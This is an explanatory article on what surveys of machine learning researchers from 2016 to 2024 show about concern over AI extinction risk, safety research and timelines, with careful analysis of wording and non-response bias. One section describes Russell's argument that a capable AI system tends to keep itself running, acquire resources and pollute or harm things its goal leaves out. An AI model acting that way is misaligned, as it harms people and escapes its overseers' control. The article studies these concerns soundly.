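# What surveys of machine learning researchers show about changing concern over AI risk

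## Who was surveyed, what were they asked, and how far can the answers be trusted?

Organisers of surveys on AI risk poll researchers who publish at the main machine learning conferences. They ask when AI might match human workers at everything, how likely AI is to lead to human extinction, and whether society should put more into AI safety research, meaning work to make AI less dangerous. The longest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. A team from the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities put similar questions to a similar population in 2019. Readers can compare the four surveys to see whether mainstream researchers have come to take extinction risk and safety work more seriously.

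Why researchers' opinions changed matters most to people who already think the risk is serious and have to decide how to spend their time. These opinions matter because researchers choose what to work on, review one another's papers and advise governments. If arguments persuaded them, that is a reason to keep making those arguments. The same effort might do more good elsewhere if their opinions changed because the technology improved, or if only the mix of people answering changed. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing who answered and what they were asked.

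### The four surveys

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 wave. That survey went to everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reported the 2019 survey's results on safety and governance, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported its forecasts. The 2022 wave first appeared on a web page, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The main account of the 2022 and 2023 waves is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), published in a journal in October 2025.

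| Survey | Run by | Authors invited | Dates | Replies | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | AI Impacts, with Oxford and Yale researchers | All from NIPS and ICML 2015 | 3 May to 28 June 2016 | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | Yes, amount not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Centre for the Governance of AI, with US universities | NeurIPS and ICML 2018, plus the 2016 respondents | 16 September to 13 October 2019 | 524 of 3,030 (17%) | Lottery: $250 gift card for one in ten |
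| ESPAI 2022 | AI Impacts | Random half of NeurIPS and ICML 2021 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | 738 of about 4,271 (17%) | Not reported |
| ESPAI 2023 | AI Impacts, with Bonn and Oxford researchers | All from six venues in 2022: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 5 to 24 October 2023 | 2,778 of 18,459 (15%) | $50 |

In the forecasting paper, Zhang and colleagues divide the same 524 replies by 2,652 newly approached authors, which gives a response rate of 20%. The larger total of 3,030 also includes people who had answered in 2016. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the 2023 survey drew on twice as many conferences as the 2022 survey, but the same page lists six venues (five conferences and a journal), compared with two in 2022.

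Each ESPAI wave drew a new sample of authors, so the series is a repeated cross-section, which can show that a group's opinion moved but not that any individual changed their mind. The group itself also changed a great deal. AI Impacts contacted 1,634 authors in 2016 and collected about 21,800 names in 2023, partly because it added venues. Researchers who entered the field after 2016 can shift the 2023 average even if nobody changed their mind.

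A panel avoids this by surveying the same people again. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues recontacted the 352 respondents from 2016. Only 84 replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. In 2016, those 49 gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming human workers by 2062; in 2019, they moved that date to 2076. The new sample's date was 2060, close to the 2058 given by the whole 2016 group. With so few people, the 14-year shift is not statistically significant, so it doesn't prove that individuals grew more sceptical while the field's overall view stayed the same. It does show that little can be inferred about individuals from a stable average. AI Impacts also recontacted earlier respondents in 2022 to build a matched panel.

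### The questions

Much of the questionnaire is about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told respondents to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore tasks like jury service where being human is part of the job. For their new sample in 2019, Zhang and colleagues used a less demanding definition, which requires machines collectively to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. AI Impacts warns that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with its own because of rewording like this.

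The "extremely bad" question goes back to 2016. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad. The question mentions human extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome, so respondents can also include others, such as a permanent dictatorship. AI Impacts assigned this question to every participant in 2022 and 2023.

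To find out what people meant by it, AI Impacts added more direct questions in 2022. The general version asks for the probability that advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A loss-of-control version narrows the cause to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023 AI Impacts added a third version, which puts a 100-year limit on the general question. Each respondent who reached this part saw one version, chosen at random. In 2022 only 149 people answered the general version and 162 the loss-of-control version. In 2023 those numbers were 1,321 and 661, and another 655 people answered the 100-year version.

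Katja Grace, who has led the surveys, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 that nobody can tell how much of the probability in these extinction-risk estimates refers to literal extinction and how much to disempowerment. The question about loss of control also drew a higher median than the general question in both 2022 and 2023 (10% against 5%), although an event with a specified cause cannot be more likely than the same event from any cause. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that this gap could be noise, or that people could find a more detailed story more believable. Noise is now the weaker explanation, because the same gap appeared in 2023 with several times as many answers.

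In the safety-priority question, AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now, from "much less" to "much more". It defined safety research as work "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems", as opposed to work on making them more capable. The examples were interpretability, long-term existential risks, formal verification and policy research on how to maximise public benefits. In 2023, half of those who got the question also saw an example about bias in AI models, which made no significant difference to the answers.

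A respondent can therefore answer "more" because they support formal verification, without considering extinction at all. The baseline can also change between surveys. If society already does more than it did in an earlier survey year, a respondent who answers "more than now" wants a higher level than the same answer implied before, so unchanged answers can hide rising demand.

Only a random subset of respondents saw the safety-priority question, and 167 people answered it in 2016, 263 in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023. Random assignment keeps such a subset representative of all respondents, but its smaller size makes the results less precise. Sampling error alone is about 8 percentage points either way for 2016 and under 3 for 2023. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues defined safety differently, as making AI systems sturdier, easier to trust and more likely to do what their operator wants. This definition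 is closer to ordinary good engineering and easier to agree with.

### Objections to the questions and the respondents

When the 2023 results came out, several researchers objected to them in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. He thought many were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Some made respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he argued that almost any answer to those questions could contribute to an alarming conclusion.

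This complaint is fair for the "extremely bad" question, where respondents were told to assume HLMI, a condition people often omit when they quote the answers. It is weaker for the extinction questions, where respondents were given no such instruction and the median answers were at least as high.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it invites speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism or what the AI could do and when. Grace replied that it is worth knowing whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should find out. That is a good reason to ask the question, but the answers are still indefinite, because two people who both write 5% may be picturing quite different events. The vagueness matters less for comparisons over time,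 because the wording was equally vague in each wave, unless what people picture has changed.

Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding, which has included money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Grace answers in the FAQ that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little incentive to please anyone, and that much of the money raised went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. Readers can judge the wording for themselves because the full questions and the anonymised data are public.

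Writing a good paper on image recognition does not qualify anyone to estimate the odds of extinction, and Grace and colleagues agree that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Only 10.3% of them reported having given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their forecasts also varied with the form of the question. People asked to name the year when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away, while the answers of people asked to give probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

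Estimates of small probabilities may be especially unreliable. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment on members of the public in which giving examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, lowered estimates of existential risk from AI by nearly six orders of magnitude. AI Impacts doubts that this explains its medians, since a researcher who means one in a million would presumably type 0 or 1 rather than 5. That seems right for the median, but it doesn't make 5% a precise figure. The researchers' forecasting skill matters little for judging whether opinion changed. Question wording matters more, because changing it can shift answers further than several years of events.

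### The people who did not answer

The most serious objection is that 85% of those invited in 2023 did not reply. This could cause non-response bias, where the people who answer hold different views from those who don't. A commenter on AI Impacts' Effective Altruism Forum post announcing the results noted that leading medical journals expect response rates above 60%, and suspected that unconcerned researchers had ignored the email.

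AI Impacts answers that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, and an expected rate of around 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people. These figures suggest that AI Impacts made a reasonable effort to get responses, but a sample with a normal response rate can still be heavily biased.

The checks on who took part are better evidence. Grace and colleagues described the topic in their invitation only as "the future of AI progress". They ran a pilot with and without payment, and payment raised participation substantially, so they paid everyone. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so the extinction questions did not drive many people away.

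They also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and complained that the six venues leave out the main conferences on AI ethics. She had also guessed, consistent with the citation figures, that junior people would be keener to respond. But seniority made little difference to the answers, as 59% of highly cited respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents.

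Perhaps the most useful check is to look at respondents with little interest in the subject. Those who had thought about the social impacts of such machines "a little" or "very little" gave a median extinction-risk estimate of 5%, the same as the whole sample, so a higher response rate among committed worriers cannot explain that median. It is less clear how much more worried the committed respondents are. In one table in the paper, 71% of those who had thought a lot put more than 10% on an "extremely bad" outcome, but another table gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more, and the two figures are hard to reconcile.

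These checks cannot exclude a difference of opinion between respondents and non-respondents of the same age, sex, employer and citation count. Dietterich, for example, is a sceptic who looked at the questions and left the survey because of them. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. If all of them would have put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome below 5%, counting them would lower the share giving it at least 5% from 58% to about 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%. That is a harsh assumption, but the calculation also leaves out more than 15,000 others who never opened the survey.

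The arithmetic is simple. Say 15% of researchers respond and 70% of them agree with some statement, while only 40% of the others do. Then agreement in the whole population is

0.15 × 70% + 0.85 × 40% = 10.5% + 34% = 44.5%.

In this example, a large majority of respondents is a minority of researchers, which requires those who agree to be nearly three times as likely to reply as those who do not (about 24% against 8%). If they were twice as likely to reply, a reported 70% would mean a true 54%; if one and a half times, 61%. In the Forum discussion, a defender of the survey thought a threefold effect implausible because the invitation was so vague, and noted that the largest demographic gaps were around one and a half times. That is a reasonable guess, but no one has measured the opinions of the people who did not reply.

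### Comparing one wave with another

A constant bias distorts a comparison between survey waves much less than it distorts any single figure. Suppose 15% of researchers respond to each wave, agreement among them rises from 50% to 70%, and agreement among the other 85% is always 30 points lower. Agreement in the whole population then rises from 24.5% to 44.5%. The respondents' figures are 25.5 points too high in both waves, so the survey still measures the 20-point rise correctly.

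Now suppose that agreement rose from 50% in the first wave to 70% in the second among respondents, but fell from 50% to 40% among non-respondents. The survey would report a rise of 20 points, although agreement among all researchers fell from 50% to 44.5%. The fall in response rates from 21% to 15% could not produce this discrepancy without a change in the gap between respondents and non-respondents. If the gap had been 30 points in both waves, the lower response rate would have added less than 2 points to the reported change.

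Some of the bias looks steady, since less-cited researchers were more willing to reply in 2016, 2019 and 2023. But the early surveys became well known, and the 2023 invitation linked to previous ones, so more recipients could guess the topic, which might have attracted people who were worried or irritated. The four added venues seem to matter little. Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among researchers who published there, although their detailed comparison covers dates for AI milestones, not extinction. Completion is a bigger concern. Only 73% of respondents finished the 2022 survey, against 95% in 2023, and 559 of 738 people answered the "extremely bad" question in 2022, against 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. AI Impacts' reassurance about people dropping out rests on the 2023 figures, so it doesn't cover the quarter of 2022 respondents who are missing when the two years are compared.

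## Which answers changed between 2016 and 2023, and which did not?

Support for AI safety research rose by about 20 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, then levelled off. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in all three ESPAI waves, although the distribution of answers changed. The expected date of HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey.

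The table gives the main answers, with the number of respondents in brackets where the papers give it. A dash means that the organisers did not ask the question or that their papers give no figure. Zhang and colleagues defined both HLMI and safety research differently, so the 2019 column is only roughly comparable with the others.

| Question | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society should prioritise safety research more | 47–49% (167) | 68% | 68% (263) | 70% (1,329) |
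| "Extremely bad" outcome: median | 5% | 2% (373) | 5% (559) | 5% (2,704) |
| "Extremely bad" outcome: mean | – | – | 14% | 9% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome: share giving at least 10% | – | – | 48% | 38% |
| "Extremely good" outcome: median | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, any cause: median, mean | – | – | 5%, 15.7% (149) | 5%, 16.2% (1,321) |
| Extinction or disempowerment, loss of control: median, mean | – | – | 10%, 20.5% (162) | 10%, 19.4% (661) |
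| Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years: median, mean | – | – | – | 5%, 14.4% (655) |
| Russell's problem is very important or among the most important | 39% | – | similar to 2023 | 54% (1,322) |
| Russell's problem is more valuable to work on than others | 8% | – | similar to 2023 | 31% (1,321) |
| Russell's problem is harder than others | 33% | – | similar to 2023 | 57% (1,274) |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 (259) | 2060 (289) | 2060 (461) | 2047 (1,714) |

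### Support for safety research

Three figures have been published for the share of respondents in 2016 who wanted safety research to have more priority. Grace and colleagues reported 48% at the time, but the breakdown in their table adds up to 47%, which Zhang and colleagues also quote. In the 2025 journal paper, Grace and colleagues gave 49%. The breakdown supports 47%. If 167 people answered, the rounded shares in the table (5%, 6%, 41%, 35% and 12%) fit only one set of whole numbers (9, 10, 69, 59 and 20 people), which means 79 people, or 47.3%, wanted more priority. Two or three more people would bring the result to 49%, so the choice of figure makes little difference.

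The later rise is too large to be sampling error, even if we start from 49%, which makes it as small as possible. The standard error of the difference between 2016 and 2022, meaning the typical size of a chance gap between two samples of this size, is

√(0.49 × 0.51 / 167 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 263) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 points.

The 19-point rise has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. The further rise from 68% to 70% in 2023 has a margin of about 6 points, so it could easily be chance.

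Researchers' support for more safety research also grew stronger. The share answering "much more" rose from 12% in 2016 to 34% in 2023, while the share answering "more" barely changed (35% and 36%). The increase came mainly from a fall in the share answering "about the same", from 41% to 22%. Few respondents wanted less safety research in either year (11% and 8%).

Much of this increase had probably happened by 2019, when Zhang and colleagues found 68% in favour of more priority. They warn that their different definition may explain some of the increase over 2016. They also left out the example about long-term existential risks, and asked about priority given by industry, academia and governments instead of by "society". Both changes could have made people more likely to answer "more". But they also let people answer "I don't know", which could have lowered the figure.

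Nobody has asked the same sample both versions of the question, so the size of this effect is unknown. If the 2019 wording added 10 points, about half the rise came before 2019 and half between 2019 and 2022. There would be no early rise only if the wording added about 20 points, which seems a lot for two questions on much the same subject. AI Impacts used the same wording in 2016 and 2022, so the rise was complete by the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

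### Russell's version of the alignment problem

AI Impacts also asked about an argument from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell worries about a machine that becomes very good at achieving the goal its designers gave it. That goal may not match human values, which are hard to write down. A capable system will also tend to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task.

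The problem comes from what the goal leaves out. If a system can adjust n variables but its goal depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those. For example, if a system's goal is to maximise a factory's output, with no mention of clean water, nothing in that goal stops it from polluting the river. In Russell's words, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Researchers now usually call this the alignment problem.

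Respondents took the argument much more seriously in 2023 than in 2016. The share who thought it pointed at no real problem, or at an unimportant one, fell from 30% to 14%, and the share who thought the problem was harder than others in AI rose from 33% to 57%. Answers changed most on the value of working on the problem now. In 2016, 63% thought this was less valuable than work on other problems and 8% thought it was more valuable. By 2023 the shares were nearly equal, at 30% and 31%.

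Opinion had moved considerably since 2016, which Grace and colleagues' summary of the 2023 result leaves out. They note, correctly, that participants did not generally think the problem more valuable to work on than others. The 2016 paper gives no count for these items, but all three changes would be larger than sampling error even with only 100 answers. The 2022 answers followed the same pattern as those from 2023, so this shift also came before ChatGPT.

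These results make the rise in support for safety research more believable, because the question about importance does not use society's current effort as its baseline. The second-highest answer was "an important problem" in the 2016 table and "a very important problem" in 2023, so its wording may have changed. People should be less likely to choose the stronger label, so if anything the true rise was larger. But someone can accept Russell's argument without expecting anything worse than badly behaved software.

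### Estimates of extinction risk

The median answer to the "extremely bad" question stayed at 5%, but between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, that 10-point fall has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so chance probably doesn't explain it. In 2023, one in ten respondents still gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 25%.

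About a quarter of the 2022 respondents did not answer this question, but their absence cannot explain the whole fall in the mean. If all 179 of them had answered 0%, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6%, still above the 2023 figure. Their absence could explain the fall in the share giving at least 10% only if no more than about 7% of them would have given an answer that high, compared with 48% of those who answered.

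The more direct questions show no such fall. The mean probability of extinction or disempowerment from any cause was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, and the mean for loss of control went from 20.5% to 19.4%. Few people answered these questions in 2022, so the margins of error are wide, at about 4 points for the general question and 4.5 for loss of control. The results still rule out a 5-point fall on the general question, but not on loss of control.

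The mean answers to the "extremely bad" question and the general extinction question were close in 2022 (14% and 15.7%) but far apart in 2023 (9% and 16.2%), even though the first question gives extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome. Respondents to that question had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may lower the figure for each, but they did so in both years, so this doesn't by itself explain the change. AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the questions in 2023, which might have affected the answers, but nobody has tested this. The evidence is consistent with estimates that stayed flat or fell slightly from 2022 to 2023, and no measure rose clearly.

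On the direct questions in 2023, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% for any cause, 51% did for loss of control and 41% did for the 100-year version. Grace and colleagues write in one place that these respondents gave more than 10%, but the wording in their abstract, "at least 10%", must be right. The median for loss of control was exactly 10%, so no more than half the respondents can have given a higher figure.

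In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found a median of only 2% for an "extremely bad" outcome. They offered nearly the same five outcomes, but asked most respondents about a less capable kind of machine, which might seem less dangerous. The difference in definition did not obviously matter, since respondents who saw the older definition had a similar overall outlook, but that group was small. The lower figure is unlikely to be due to chance, because at least half the 2019 respondents answered 2% or less, while only 42% of the 2023 respondents answered below 5%.

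Optimism declined more clearly than the 5% median suggests. The median probability of an "extremely good" outcome was 20% in 2016 and 2019, and 10% in 2022 and 2023. Zhang and colleagues summarise all five outcomes in one score, where "on balance good" counts as 1 and "more or less neutral" as 0. By their calculation the average was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019, which is not a significant difference. Applying the same scale to the 2023 means, with 2 for extremely good and −2 for extremely bad, gives

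(2 × 23 + 29 − 18 − 2 × 9) / 100 = 0.39.

Researchers were still hopeful on balance in 2023, when 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but they were less hopeful than the groups surveyed earlier.

### Why a median can stay still while opinion moves

The median is the middle answer when answers are put in order, so it doesn't show how far the others lie from it. Suppose five people put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 20%, and another five put it at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The second group includes someone who thinks catastrophe is impossible and someone who thinks it is as likely as not, but both groups have a median of 5%. Their means are 7.2% and 13.2%.

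The median can also miss changes in opinion because people round their answers. When asked for a small probability, they tend to write 1, 5 or 10 and seldom 6 or 7, so the median stays at one of these values until enough people change their answers, and then it jumps. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%, and the median was 5%. If slightly more than half had done so, the median would have doubled to 10%. In 2023 the share fell to 38%, but the median was still 5%.

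The same effect exaggerates the gap between the two main extinction questions. In 2023 the median for loss of control (10%) was twice the median for any cause (5%), but the shares of respondents giving at least 10% differed by only 4 points and the means by only 3. It is still odd that the question about loss of control, which is narrower, got higher answers.

A few people answering 80% or 90% can raise the mean a lot. On the general extinction question, the mean was 16% and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread, was 23 percentage points. The share of respondents who answer above a fixed threshold, such as 10%, is easier to compare across survey waves, and it would be more useful if the organisers published it for every wave.

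### When researchers expect HLMI

In 2016 and 2022, respondents gave almost the same year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 2061 and 2060, but in 2023 they gave 2047. The 10% date changed much less, from 2025 in the 2016 survey to 2029 in 2022 and 2027 in 2023. AI Impacts asked other respondents a similar-sounding question, when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their 50% dates were much later: 2138 in 2016, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023.

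Forecasts for particular tasks changed less. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year. Grace and colleagues report that, compared with 2016, forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later.

These dates also depend on the statistical method. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts. Grace and colleagues had fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the probabilities for each year. Adamczewski took the median instead, used curves that pass exactly through each person's answers, and combined the questions about tasks and occupations. Together, these choices gave a 50% date of 2073.

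The resulting date, 2073, is 26 years later than the published 2047, though both come from the same answers. That gap is twice the change between 2022 and 2023. Most of it comes from combining the two questions and using medians, and the choice of curve hardly matters. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better method, and recommends publishing the range of opinion alongside any single date. For automation by 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

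Dates calculated by different methods are therefore not comparable. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, got 2058 for the 2016 wave, while Grace and colleagues got 2061. The fall from 2060 to 2047 is a valid comparison because Grace and colleagues treated both waves in the same way. They also compared the raw answers of people who were asked for a number of years, leaving out the most extreme answers, and found that the expected wait had shortened by about 12 years (confidence interval roughly 8 to 17). This comparison involved no curve-fitting, so the shift is probably real even though the year 2047 itself is fragile.

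In 2023 researchers expected HLMI much sooner than before, but their estimates of extinction risk did not rise. These views are compatible because the "extremely bad" question is conditional on HLMI arriving at some point, regardless of when. Still, anyone who thinks safety work needs time might have expected shorter timelines to raise concern. Expectations about what happens after HLMI were also stable. In all three waves the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty.

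### Other worries, and the speed of progress

In 2023 AI Impacts added a question on how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, which 1,345 people answered. The shares choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern were highest for these five:

- false information such as deepfakes, 86%
- manipulation of public opinion on a large scale, 79%
- dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, 73%
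- authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, 73%
- worsening economic inequality, 71%

A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh of the eleven scenarios by the share of respondents reporting "extreme" concern. Respondents were mostly more worried about what people will do with AI than about AI escaping control. The ranking doesn't show how likely they thought each scenario was, because someone might be concerned about a mild harm that is nearly certain or a terrible one that is unlikely. There is only one wave of answers, so they can't show a trend.

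In 2023, 55% of respondents said that concerns about future risks from AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research, compared with 59% in 2022.

Another new question was what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Of the 675 who answered, 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Only 5% chose "much slower", while 16% chose "much faster". The share who supported more safety research, 70%, was twice the share who chose a slower pace, so not everyone who supported that research can be assumed to support a pause.

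## What do other polls of researchers show, up to 2026?

Other polls of AI researchers have produced results that seem to conflict, mostly because the questions differed and partly because the respondents did. In one poll, only 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI, while in another, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

These polls can't extend the ESPAI trend past 2023, because none used the same question with a comparable sample. AI Impacts appears to have published no newer wave. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (March 2026), a study of an audience at Harvard University, still used the 2023 answers as its benchmark.

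The NLP Community Metasurvey of 2022 polled researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. It found that 36% thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war. In an early example of a misleading headline, Improve the News' *Survey* said these researchers "fear" such a catastrophe. That is a stronger claim, because someone who puts the chance at 1% could call it plausible without worrying much about it.

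### The University College London survey

The largest of these polls came from a team at University College London (UCL). In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers in 92 countries. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to a large preprint archive between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random 99,516 of them. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and was only in English. Participants were unpaid.

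O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the survey (7,595). Only 5,318 finished it, and the 4,260 included in the analysis are 4.3% of those invited. Non-response bias is therefore at least as serious a worry as in ESPAI, where 15% replied in 2023. The team accepts that people who wanted to answer such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly.

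The survey also covered a wider group than AI Impacts did, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, as well as researchers who publish at the main machine learning conferences. The answers are also older than the paper's date suggests. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that they were collected before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

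The 3% figure comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into draft categories. The team then revised the categories and sorted the rest by hand, giving each answer up to three labels. The table lists the four most common worries, followed by the categories closest to what ESPAI asked about.

| Category | Share of answers |
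|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI (superintelligent or sentient systems) | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk came sixteenth, but its exact share depends on how the UCL team divided the categories. The main coder acknowledges in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this took subjective judgment. The team counted extinction and disempowerment separately, while ESPAI put them in the same question. The team also had a separate category for alignment and control, where one typical answer was about using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it is aligned with human interests.

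The existential risk, disempowerment, and alignment and control categories together cover at most 8.4% of answers, or less if some answers carried two of these labels. That is close to the figure for misinformation. Including the advanced AI and safety categories would raise the maximum to 12%. But nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so what people do with AI remains the more common worry however the categories are combined. Even so, the 3% figure is too low as a count of everyone whose main worry is losing control of AI.

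About half the respondents (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The survey did not define AGI, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Among those who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Overall, 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

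### Open questions and probability questions

O'Donovan and colleagues think ESPAI's framing undermines the value of its findings. They object to treating AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and to asking them for a probability when they might prefer to describe the problem another way. They cite work in the sociology of technology suggesting that the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than people one step removed. Researchers can't express that uncertainty in a single number. Dietterich told Scientific American that he doubts most people who answer such surveys carry out a careful risk analysis.

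This criticism is right about individual answers, because someone who writes 5% might have thought about the question for years or for ten seconds, and the number doesn't show which. It is less convincing as a claim that ESPAI hides disagreement within the field. The published answers vary widely, and that disagreement is lost only when people quote the median alone.

Answers to open questions also leave out information, because each respondent can name only one main worry and doesn't say how likely they think it is. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance can still name AI-generated misinformation as the top worry, regarding it as certain because it is already happening.

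Suppose 1,000 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5%. Nobody will name extinction if they answer the open question with the harm they consider most likely, but everybody probably will if they answer with the harm that has the highest expected number of deaths, since 5% of eight billion people is 400 million. The share naming extinction could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%, even though they all agree on its probability.

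ESPAI's results fit this explanation, since its 2023 respondents were also more concerned about false information than about an AI system with the wrong goals. So the two surveys roughly agree on which worries come first, even though ESPAI became known for showing that researchers fear extinction and the UCL survey for showing the opposite.

If researchers took a one-in-twenty chance of extinction literally, we would expect more than 3% of them to put it first. Perhaps many of them don't use such probabilities to decide what matters, or perhaps the UCL respondents would have given lower ones. The UCL team did not ask for probabilities, so we can't tell which from its survey.

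### Polls that ask about risk more broadly

Other recent polls suggest that many researchers see serious risks in AI, but they provide little evidence of views on extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, published in 2025, which grouped respondents by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9%, saw both as high, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% were mainly positive and 9.5% were sceptical. Only about 8% of those invited took part.

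In a poll of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly. The first option is hard to object to, so the result is weak evidence of how large respondents think the risks are. In 2025, the Pew Research Center published a survey of 1,013 AI experts. Both the experts and the American public wanted more regulation, but the experts were more optimistic about the technology.

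*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a much more alarming result, but it used a lower threshold for catastrophe. In late 2025, 272 international experts rated 24 risks in a Delphi study, answering in several rounds with the chance to revise their answers after seeing what the group thought. They estimated that if business continued as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030.

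The Delphi estimates sound far worse than ESPAI's median of 5% with no time limit, partly because the Delphi study defines catastrophe more broadly. It could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much. When the experts assumed that people would take practical steps to reduce the risks, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Several of these could cause more than $100 billion in losses without any AI system escaping human control.

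### Field's survey

Severin Field, a researcher at the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which supports work on AI safety, surveyed experts to learn why they disagree so much about these risks. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of those contacted had published at NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the fellowship.

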